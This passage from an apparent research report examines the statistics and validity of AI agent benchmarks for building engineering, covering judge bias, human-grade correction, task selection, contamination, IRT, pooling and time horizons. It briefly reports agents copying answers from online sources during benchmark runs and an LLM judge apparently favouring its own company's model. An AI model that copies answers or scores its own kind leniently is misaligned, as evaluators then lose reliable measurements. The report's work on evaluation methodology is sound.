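However, a judge may be more lenient to some models than to others. On the 44 rubric tasks in Claude Code, switching from the Claude judge to the Gemini judge raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 3.6 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by only 1.3. This 2.3-point difference suggests that at least one judge favours its own model. Averaged over all 85 tasks, the difference is about 1.2 points, which is small compared with most gaps on PLE. But Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 2.3 points when Claude Opus 5.5 is the judge, and a judge from a third company would make that comparison more convincing.

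Researchers often justify using an LLM judge by reporting that it agrees closely with human graders, then run significance tests on its scores. Arawjo found that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect", probably because an accurate judge adds little noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

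For example, a judge might score two equally good agents on 20 tasks and give one of them 3 extra points per task for longer reports. If the score differences between the agents have a standard deviation of 5 points across tasks, the standard error is 1.1 points and the false lead is statistically significant. A much noisier judge might raise the standard deviation to 20 points and the standard error to 4.5, and the same lead would not be significant.

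### Correcting a judge with human grades

Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of human grades to estimate a judge's bias and remove it. A person and the judge both grade n deliverables, and the judge alone grades N others. The corrected average is the judge's average score on the N deliverables plus the average of human score minus judge score on the n that both graded.

Suppose the judge gives an average of 62% to 300 deliverables from separate tasks. On 30 more, its scores are 5 points higher than the human scores on average, so the corrected average is 57%. The standard error has one part for each sample:

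standard error = √(s_judge²/N + s_diff²/n)

If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is √(25²/300 + 10²/30) = 2.3 points. With only the 30 human grades, and the same spread of 25 points, it would be 4.6. The judge is useful despite its bias because the bias is fairly consistent.

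The method helps little on a set of 20 tasks. Arawjo's evalstats software requires at least 15 human grades, partly because earlier research found that the correction works poorly with very few. That leaves five tasks for the judge. With the same spreads, the basic formula gives a standard error of 11.5 points, which is worse than the 6.5 points from the 15 human grades alone. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it adds little information. With the best possible weight, the standard error would be 5.7 points. Grading the last five tasks by hand gives 5.6 points without any correction.

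The correction becomes worthwhile with more tasks, if the judge is good enough. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between human and judge scores should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.85. With a judge that accurate, 15 human grades on PLE's 44 rubric tasks would be about as informative as 34 without the judge. Each agent needs its own human grades, because the judge may favour some agents over others. For 14 models with one run per task, engineers would grade 210 deliverables instead of 616.

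## Do results on hand-picked tasks carry over to engineering work in general?

An agent's rank on a hand-picked benchmark probably carries over to other engineering work better than its score does. Builders choose tasks that they can obtain, that a grader can check and that are hard for current agents, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that an agent could do half of a firm's work. This selection affects comparisons between agents less, unless the builders used one of those agents to choose the tasks. No published study seems to have checked these scores against a random sample of real engineering jobs, so the evidence is indirect.

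### Which work the tasks represent

A confidence interval accounts for the chance of drawing these tasks rather than others from the same population. A benchmark builder could define that population clearly by listing every job that a group of firms finished last year, then draw 50 at random, but hardly anyone does this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 7.0% chose their items purely at random, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out that no single population is correct, because the right mix of tasks depends on the intended use.

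Guo and colleagues write that the mix of tasks in EngDesign "naturally reflects the domain expertise of our contributors" and the strictness of their reviews. EngDesign has 18 tasks on control systems, 18 on signal processing and only five on analogue circuits. The mix can decide which model comes first. In the original 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 led with 34.4%, ahead of o4-mini-high with 34.0% and o3-high with 33.6%. If the nine fields counted equally, the order would reverse, with o3-high at 32.5%, o4-mini-high at 32.2% and o3 at 31.1%. These gaps are too small to mean much in either order, but the overall score doesn't show that the ranking depends on who volunteered tasks.

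PLE has 30 mechanical tasks, 27 electrical, 18 civil and 10 structural. A firm can adjust the overall score to its own mix of work by multiplying the average score in each discipline by that discipline's share of its work and adding the results. The table shows this calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

| Mix of work | Score |
|---|---|
| PLE's own mix | 50.6% |
| Equal shares of all four disciplines | 51.9% |
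| 60% civil, 40% structural | 60.6% |
| 70% mechanical, 30% electrical | 43.6% |

The same agent's weighted score is 17 points higher for the third firm than for the fourth. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies on small groups of tasks. If scores have a standard deviation of 35 points across tasks, the average over ten structural tasks has a standard error of 11 points. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of work that the benchmark lacks, and engineering benchmarks differ widely in the work they include. Han and colleagues count only 13 of EngDesign's 101 tasks and 3 of Frontier-Eng's 47 as professional physical engineering.

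The need for a grader excludes other work. Engineers who propose a task for PLE's agent pipeline must describe how a script or rubric could check the result, and Buildrix accepts only projects with a numerical scoring scheme. Persuading a planning authority or deciding whether a client needs a new building would be hard to include. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress is easy to verify, but they are significantly weaker on challenges that require strategic judgment. If the same holds in engineering, choosing checkable tasks raises scores. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than that of choosing difficult tasks, which lowers scores.

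### Selecting tasks that agents fail

PLE's average score depends partly on a cutoff its builders chose. For the 41 tasks built with agents, the pipeline kept redesigning each task until the Solver's average score over three attempts fell below that cutoff. A lower cutoff would have produced harder tasks and lower scores. The 44 tasks that engineers wrote alone did not go through this loop. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 53.1% on these 44 tasks and 48.0% on the other 41, but the difference doesn't measure the loop's effect because the two groups also contain different kinds of work.

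Filtering can distort comparisons too. Suppose agents A and B each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, and B solves 15 of the 40 that A fails. If the benchmark's builders keep only those 40 tasks, A then scores 0% and B scores 37.5%, although they are equally good. If the builders keep only the 25 tasks that both agents fail, both score 0%, and a third agent of the same ability would probably look better than either. Real filtering distorts scores less, because builders keep some tasks that the agent can solve and because an agent that failed a task once may pass it the next time.

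*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports this effect in older language tests. The filtered sets could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. On two tests of sentence reasoning, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, so close together that a few answers could change the ranking.

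PLE is most likely to underrate Claude Opus 5, which served as the Solver. Its best score is 42.6%, just behind Gemini 4 Argon's 43.2%. If the redesigns lowered its score on the 41 tasks by only 1.3 points, that would explain the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the same company and may share some of its weaknesses, in which case PLE also understates Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra. On the other hand, Claude Opus 5 also built the tasks, which could help models that interpret a brief the way it does. The redesigns don't appear to have handicapped Hermes, the Solver's scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5's score drops less between the engineers' tasks and the agent-built ones in Hermes (1.2 points) than in any other scaffold.

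OWE-Bench calibrated the difficulty of its tasks with four models, which reduces the risk that the tasks are unusually hard for one model in particular. The four were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Cole and colleagues sent a task back if a leading agent's average over three attempts got two thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. The top scorer, Claude Fable 5.2, was not among the four, so selection may have contributed to its 10.4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were not among the four either, and both scored lower than three of the four.

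Difficulty filters also remove routine work. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that they can remove from a benchmark skills that a job requires but the filter model already performs well on. An engineering firm would quickly notice if an agent became worse at simple cable sizing, but the agent's score might not change on a benchmark that leaves out such tasks.

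Other conclusions hold even though the tasks were hand-picked. An agent that breaks a safety rule on a realistic task has shown a real weakness, however the task was chosen. Large gaps between models, such as Gemini 4 Argon's 15-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on PLE, are also fairly reliable when neither model was used to filter the tasks.

### What would show that agents can do building engineering?

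A benchmark has construct validity if its score measures the ability people say it measures. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers in their review offered any evidence of this. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so the engineering sets of 2025 and 2026 are unusual in using them.

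Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence. For each kind, the table compares the evidence needed to support the claim that agents can do building engineering with what the Buildrix pilot provides.

| Question | Evidence the claim needs | Buildrix pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ability defined? | A list of the jobs that count as building engineering | Eight domains, taken from professional committees and an international research programme |
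| Do the tasks cover it? (content validity) | Several tasks per domain, from many engineers | Eight tasks, five of them in operations and control; four domains have none |
| Are the conditions realistic? (ecological validity) | Requests as engineers write them, with somebody to answer questions | Real projects, but agents succeed in only 5% of runs until somebody clarifies the request |
| Does the score predict later results? (predictive validity) | Success on new projects at about the rate the score suggests | Not tested |
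| Do similar tests agree? (convergent validity) | A similar order of agents on other building benchmarks | Not tested |
| Do different tests disagree? (discriminant validity) | An order that differs from the one on general coding tests | Not tested |

The pilot therefore supports the narrower claim that agents can complete several well-specified building tasks, mostly in operations and control. Even this claim may be slightly too strong, because seven of the eight tasks came from contributors who described themselves as agent builders and who may know which jobs suit an agent.

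The last two rows of the table are harder to satisfy than they look. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as tests of the same ability did. In some cases, a shared answer format affected agreement more than a shared subject. One test of social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. All 56 benchmarks use single exchanges, so agent benchmarks may behave differently. Still, if PLE and Buildrix ranked agents in the same order, that alone would not show that either measures building engineering, because both might mainly measure how well an agent handles files and writes code.

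### Comparing agents with engineers

Jiang and colleagues report an average score of 78 for agents on Buildrix and 84 for engineers. Each task has one engineer, who also supplied the scoring criteria, and the task entered the benchmark only if that engineer's result passed. This rule guarantees the engineers' 100% success rate. The 84 therefore does not measure what engineers can do, and the two averages do not show that agents are nearly as good as engineers.

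The engineers scored only 27 on calibrating a thermal model and 56 on forecasting occupancy, and the pass thresholds are close to those scores. For the overall average to be 84, the other six engineers must have averaged about 98. One would expect scores that high when people help write the marking scheme for work they have already finished. The agents matched or beat the engineer on the two low-scoring tasks and on the heat pump model, and trailed on the other five.

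The agents and engineers also worked under different conditions. The agents started from clarified requests, whereas the 8 to 160 hours the engineers reported may include time spent working out what the job was. Other differences hurt the agents, and an LLM grader traced 11 of their 30 failures to faults in the environment, such as the missing network access. If all 11 runs had succeeded, the agents' success rate would have been 87% instead of 79%.

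A better baseline uses several people per task, none of whom wrote its grader. *RE-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark with seven machine-learning research tasks, collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, or about ten per task. 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. With only one expert per task, the human score could easily have been zero on one task and better than the reference on the next. The 71 attempts took 568 hours of expert work, and the same design would take far more for week-long jobs.

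The RE-Bench results on agents are now dated. According to the abstract as listed by MATS, a research fellowship programme, experts narrowly beat the best agents of 2024 when both had eight hours, and scored twice as high when both had 32 hours spread over several attempts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a survey from September 2026, found no newer results comparing agents with experts in this way. Agents have since improved on the tasks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro did better on RE-Bench than the Gemini 2.5 models, though its total was still well below the level at which Google would raise an alert. However, that report is a year old, and its summary of the result includes no human scores.

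Current agents probably beat the 2024 experts at eight hours, since the experts' lead was narrow and agents have since taken on software projects that last days or weeks. The 32-hour result is harder to predict. The experts won at that length because they made better use of extra time, but agents now use extra time much better than they did then. On OWE-Bench, doubling the time limit adds about 5 points for the two GPT models tested, and up to about 10 for the two Claude models. No engineers attempted the OWE-Bench tasks, though, so these results don't show whether agents would now beat experts at 32 hours.

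### Leaked tasks and ageing benchmarks

A score doesn't carry over to new work if the agent saw the answers in training or found them online during the run. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2024 reanalysis of SWE-bench in which one agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4% after corrections for leaked solutions and weak tests. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. People labelled 53 runs on a science benchmark by hand and found that the agent had copied the answer from a source in 38 of them. Those labels were used to test an automatic detector, so they don't show how common copying is in general.

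PLE blocks internet access during runs, and Han and colleagues plan to publish only 29 of the 85 tasks. A model that trained on the public tasks should score higher on them than on the 56 private ones, but there are too few tasks to detect this reliably. If scores have a standard deviation of 35 points across tasks, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 8 points, so a leak that raised public scores by 10 points would usually go unnoticed. It would be better to compare a new model with an older one on every task and check whether the gain is larger on the public tasks. If the gains have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error falls to 4.6 points.

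When an evaluator runs a commercial model on private tasks, the task files normally go to the company that serves the model, so the tasks are not completely secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments to address this problem. Such protection could be well worth the trouble for a benchmark that cost several hundred thousand dollars to build.

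A benchmark also stops being useful once agents reach its ceiling. Han and colleagues consider Frontier-Eng close to that point because the best agent beats the baseline on 46 of 47 tasks (97.9%). This is weak evidence of saturation, since the baseline is only a starting design and beating it can leave a lot of room for improvement. On OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 beat the baseline at least once on all 26 tasks but averaged only 29.1%. Frontier-Eng may still separate good agents by how far they improve each design.

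Other benchmarks have become outdated. The best agent of 2024 scored 21% on the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. By late 2025 a newer model had reached 78%, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that the maintainers then declared the benchmark solved. But progress varies by task. In *Messier* (2026), which collects results from many agent benchmarks, the best combined score for calling software functions is 0.97, while professional workflows remain difficult. Whole engineering jobs are among those difficult workflows for now, but a low score from 2025 is poor evidence about an agent released in late 2026.

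### Are a few realistic tasks better than thousands of simple ones?

The main argument for small curated sets is that simple questions leave out most of the job. An engineer has to find out which drawing is current, notice when two documents disagree and produce a file that somebody else can use. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) argues that benchmarks can end up measuring test-taking instead of professional competence, and gives certification exams as one example. Adding thousands of exam questions would make the measurement more precise, but it would still measure test-taking. Bean and colleagues recommend better sampling over size, since a small, well-designed set can have higher construct validity than a large one. This supports small sets whose tasks are carefully chosen, but most engineering benchmarks don't meet that condition.

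The main argument against hand-picked tasks is that a few authors think of only a few kinds of task. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, studied this on tau²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its designers wrote scenarios first and then worked out which software tools an agent would need. Keren and colleagues instead generated many plausible sequences of tool calls, picked a varied selection and had a language model write a task around each one. The new tasks contain more than twice as many distinct tool combinations, and Gemini-3-Flash's scores fell from 82–94% to 28–61%. But the new tasks also have vaguer, less cooperative customers and misleading database records, so the drop doesn't show how much the narrow choice of tasks had inflated the old scores.

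OWE-Bench provides the most direct evidence from engineering, although it tests new cases within a task, not new tasks. Cole and colleagues scored the agents' final work on both the cases the agents could see and hidden ones. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, the hidden scores were 18 points lower on average. The drop was about 11 points where the hidden cases resembled the visible ones, but 67 to 70 points on two tasks that required a model to work on new machines or in new regions. The ranking of the 14 AI models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked fifth on the visible cases and eighth on the hidden ones.

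Ranks are safer to carry over than scores, but the evidence has limits. The 14 models' scores range from 1% to 55%, and a high correlation is easy to get when scores are that far apart. The order can also change with the working conditions. With an eighth of the usual time, about an hour on a typical task, GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points, but at the full limit it loses by 10. The overall winner is therefore the wrong choice for a firm that wants answers within an hour. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which scores kept rising up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A benchmark with a tight limit can therefore understate what an agent would do for a customer willing to wait longer.

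Evidence from real work is thin and mostly comes from software and research. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent did substantial engineering over six days, but experts rejected both of its papers. Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, but the result fits METR's observation that agents are weaker where the work needs judgment.

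An engineering firm could run a much better test by picking 30 of its upcoming jobs at random and having both an agent and the engineer who would normally do the job attempt each one. Other engineers would then say which results they would sign, without being told who produced them. With 30 jobs, the margin of error on the agent's success rate would be about ±17 percentage points. That is wide, but enough to tell whether an agent that scores 50% on PLE can handle a fifth of the firm's ordinary work or four fifths of it.

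## Which statistical methods get more out of the same tasks?

Statistical methods can cut the number of tasks an evaluator has to run by half or more, but they help much less when a benchmark has only a few dozen tasks in total. If 500 tasks exist and the evaluator can run only 50, results from earlier agents help predict how a new agent would do on the other 450. If only 20 tasks exist, there are no earlier results beyond those 20, so the evaluator has to rely on an assumption, for example that an agent is about as good at structural work as at other engineering.

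Running fewer tasks saves money, but it doesn't make the benchmark more representative. Even if a method could perfectly predict an agent's score on all 85 PLE tasks from 20 of them, that score would still have a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate of the agent's performance on engineering work in general, because the benchmark has only 85 tasks.

### Predicting results on tasks the agent skipped

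Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it makes scores comparable even if people answer different questions. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. Each task also has a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An agent succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose a benchmark has 30 easy tasks (difficulty b = −2), 30 medium ones (b = 0) and 30 hard ones (b = 2), all with discrimination a = 1.

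| Tasks | Agent with ability 0 | Agent with ability 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| Medium | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Hard | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

A new agent attempts ten of the medium tasks and passes seven. Its 70% success rate corresponds to an ability of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. At that ability, the formula predicts the agent would pass 95% of the easy tasks and 24% of the hard ones, so its score on the whole benchmark would be about 63%.

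This prediction assumes that tasks that were hard for earlier agents are also hard for the new one. If the new agent has a simulator that lets it solve half of the hard tasks, its true score is about 72%, and its results on the ten medium tasks do not reveal the error.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used IRT to shrink MMLU from about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to 100. They used the results of language models that had already answered every question to estimate which abilities each question required and how hard it was. They then grouped similar questions into clusters, chose one question from each, and weighted it by the cluster's size. The IRT model predicted the answers to the questions they left out. The average error for newly released models was under 2 points, compared with about 4 for a random sample of 100 questions.

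An expert benchmark rarely has enough earlier results to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination, which means 170 parameters for 85 tasks. PLE's 86 configurations might be enough, although they share only 14 language models. The Buildrix pilot's six models would be too few.

### Choosing tasks of medium difficulty

Ndzomga proposes a simpler rule for agents, running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. In IRT, the information from one result about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success, so a task with a 5% chance gives about a fifth as much information as one with a 50% chance.

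He tested the rule on eight benchmarks by choosing the tasks without the new agent's results and then checking where the agent ranked. On seven of them, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the average correlation with the full ranking was between 0.93 and 0.95. One of these benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks. About 15 of them, chosen by the rule, gave a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.78 for the same number of random tasks and 0.59 for the worst random selection.

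Scores were harder to predict than ranks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores when some earlier agents shared the new agent's scaffold, and 65% when none did. Between those two cases, the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

The rule needs tasks of medium difficulty, and hard benchmarks may have few. On SciCode, the eighth benchmark, only four of the 65 tasks were in the band, and the rank correlation dropped to 0.74. Choosing the hardest tasks worked worst, with an average correlation of 0.64, because a task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them. Keeping only the tasks that current agents fail therefore makes a benchmark last longer but makes its ranking of those agents less accurate.

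Before it can start, a team also needs results on every task from five to ten earlier agents, or from about 15 for a stable choice of tasks. After a large jump in ability, medium-difficulty tasks become easy, and the team has to run the full benchmark again.

### Recovering the full score from a tenth of the tasks

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, aim to estimate the full score. They group two tasks together if every earlier agent had the same result on both, and use a model similar to IRT to predict how often a new agent will succeed in each group. After the agent attempts a task, they update its estimated ability and the predicted success rate for that task's group. In most of their tests, the next task was the one expected to reduce uncertainty in the full score the most. When the budget runs out, they add the observed successes to those predicted for the remaining tasks.

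The table shows the average error, in percentage points, after running 10% of the tasks in four versions of SWE-bench.

| | Lite | Verified | Full | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 30 of 300 | 50 of 500 | 229 of 2,294 | 73 of 730 |
| Earlier agents used | 26–27 | 52–53 | 10–11 | 10–11 |
| Average of random tasks | 6.6 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Average of medium-difficulty tasks | 18.4 | 16.4 | 24.7 | 22.8 |
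| Medium-difficulty tasks, adjusted by regression | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| HSPR | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The second method's large errors are expected because a set without very easy or very hard tasks has a different average from the full set. It still ordered about 98% of agent pairs correctly on Pro. Most of HSPR's advantage comes from choosing each task based on earlier results. When it used random tasks instead, its average error across the four benchmarks rose from 1.7 to 3.1 points.

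A much stronger agent might not follow this pattern. On Pro, 37% of the tasks had not been solved by any earlier agent, and the agents under test solved only 2% of those. An agent that could solve half of them would score about 18 points higher than the pattern predicts. HSPR can correct for this if it runs the agent on some of these tasks, and on the full SWE-bench it spent 13% of its runs on tasks of this kind. But the agents under test came from the same collection as the earlier ones and could share a model or scaffold with them, so the study doesn't show how well the correction works after a large jump in ability.

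It is also unclear whether HSPR would work on a small benchmark. A tenth of PLE is eight or nine tasks, and the smallest budget Chen and colleagues tried was 15 tasks. Skipping the other nine-tenths of PLE would save about $1,300 per round with Claude Opus 5.5. That is worthwhile for a team that tests a new version of its agent every week, but small next to the $335,000 that engineers received for building the tasks.

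### Estimating a discipline from five tasks

Partial pooling estimates an agent's score in one discipline by combining its average in that discipline with its average on the whole benchmark. The discipline average gets more weight if the discipline has more tasks. Suppose an agent averages 50% overall and 80% on the five structural tasks. Partial pooling would put its structural score between the two, because five tasks are too few to rely on alone but still provide some evidence.

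The usual way to do this is a hierarchical Bayesian model. It assumes that the disciplines' true averages vary around the overall average with standard deviation τ, and that task scores vary around their discipline's average with standard deviation σ. If a discipline has n tasks, the estimate is:

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

estimate = w × discipline average + (1 − w) × overall average

With τ = 10 points, σ = 35 points and five tasks, w is 100/(100 + 245), or 0.29, so the estimate for structural work is 0.29 × 80 + 0.71 × 50, or about 59%. The margin of error shrinks from ±31 points to ±17. With 30 structural tasks, w would be 0.71 and the estimate would be 71%.

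Pooling assumes that structural work is a typical discipline for this agent. It lowers the average error over many disciplines, but it makes the estimate worse for a real exception. If the agent has a specialised tool for structural analysis, its true success rate there might be 80%, and the pooled estimate would be 21 points too low.

Pooling can also fail when a discipline is hard for every agent, as with the five analogue circuit tasks in EngDesign. OpenAI's o3 passed 34.4% of the whole benchmark but none of these five. If the overall pass rate counts as much as ten extra tasks, pooling raises o3's estimated pass rate on circuits to 23%. That is probably far too high, because all 12 AI models failed all five tasks. A better statistical model would also include a difficulty for each discipline, shared by all agents, which would keep the estimate close to zero.

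The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software fits hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. Google used such models in *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors in which people played learners and experts rated the results. Each participant talked to each system several times and each expert rated each system several times, so treating the ratings as independent would have made the findings look more certain than they were.

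### When the prior decides the answer

The 59% estimate depends on the assumption that disciplines differ by about 10 points. The next table uses the same five results and varies only that assumption.

| Assumed spread between disciplines (τ) | Estimate for structural work | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 43% to 62% |
| 10 points | 59% | 42% to 75% |
| 20 points | 69% | 44% to 93% |

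The first row suggests that the agent is ordinary at structural work, while the last suggests that it is probably good. The narrowest interval comes from the strongest assumption, not from better evidence.

A hierarchical model can estimate τ from the data instead, but a benchmark with four disciplines provides only four averages for the estimate. Even if those averages were exact, a 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, so the prior on τ still has a large influence. Arawjo agrees that Bayesian methods suit small samples, although his own software doesn't use them. Anyone who uses them on a few dozen tasks should report the result under several priors, as in the table. Results from other agents on the same benchmark can help choose a sensible range if the new agent's strengths are similar enough.

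### Human working time as a scale of difficulty

METR's time horizon doesn't need earlier agents because it measures task difficulty in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The average is a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

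P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of the human time t in place of difficulty and the horizon h in place of ability. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should pass 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 1.2 hours.

An agent with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still always pass some tasks of that length and always fail others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always passed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

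The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

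The relation between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for an agent could be even weaker in engineering. Routing pipes and cables to 128 cabinets takes a person a long time partly because the work is repetitive, which may not make it hard for an agent. Deciding which of two conflicting drawings is current might take an engineer five minutes, yet the same agent might fail at it. A new agent that was unusually good at repetitive work would get a long time horizon, and a user could wrongly conclude that it can handle every shorter task.

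### How few long tasks support the time horizon

METR's task set is large by the standards of expert benchmarks, but most of its tasks are too short to test the best agents. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the time horizon estimate to 2.3 times. The tasks were still too short to measure the next model precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

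In a later analysis, METR (2026) tested how much the horizons of recent models depend on the method.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove a mistaken penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | From 12 to 9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Leave out the public tasks | From 12 to 7.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 |
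| Limit human times to 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

The penalty worked like a prior that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. It mattered most for the strongest models, which had too few failures on long tasks to override it. In the second row, better results on short tasks oddly lower the horizon. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and move its midpoint toward longer tasks, so removing them makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

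The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from Claude Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and most of the reasonable alternatives it tried gave results inside the existing intervals. It also found that using the same slope for every model predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than estimating a slope for each. Sharing one slope is the extreme form of pooling, and it helped because the separate estimates were so noisy.

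The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times from people's attempts and used an expert's estimate. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the data support the trend much better than they support any single horizon.

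If an agent passes nearly every task, its estimated time horizon depends on tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the model on short-answer questions without written reasoning. The first estimate was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all scored zero, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new version in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer tasks, for which human completion times are estimated, and more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models had to design new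 AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

An engineering benchmark could use the time scale if its builders recorded how long engineers took. Buildrix already collects such times, but it has only eight tasks and one engineer's report for each, so a time horizon estimated from them would be little more than a guess.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Sequential testing lets an evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It is most useful when each result is expensive, as when a firm tests an agent on the firm's own upcoming jobs.

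Suppose the firm would adopt an agent that succeeds on 60% of its jobs and reject one that succeeds on 30%. A success is twice as likely at 60% as at 30%, so each success multiplies the evidence for the agent by 2. Each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. The evidence starts at 1, and the firm stops testing when the evidence reaches 19 or falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of adopting a 30% agent, or of rejecting a 60% agent, to about 5% each. The firm can adopt the agent after five straight successes or reject it after six straight failures.

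This takes about 16 jobs on average if the true rate is 30% or 60%, while a fixed-length trial would need about 30 for the same error rates. If the true rate is 90%, six jobs are usually enough. At 45%, halfway between 30% and 60%, the average is about 27 and some trials take much longer, so the firm should set a maximum number of jobs in advance.

An evaluator can't get the same saving by repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Keeping the rate at 5% requires lowering the threshold at each check to about 0.016.

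On a finished benchmark, stopping after 16 tasks instead of 30 saves only about $240 per agent at PLE's highest price, but in the firm's trial it could save weeks of engineers' time.

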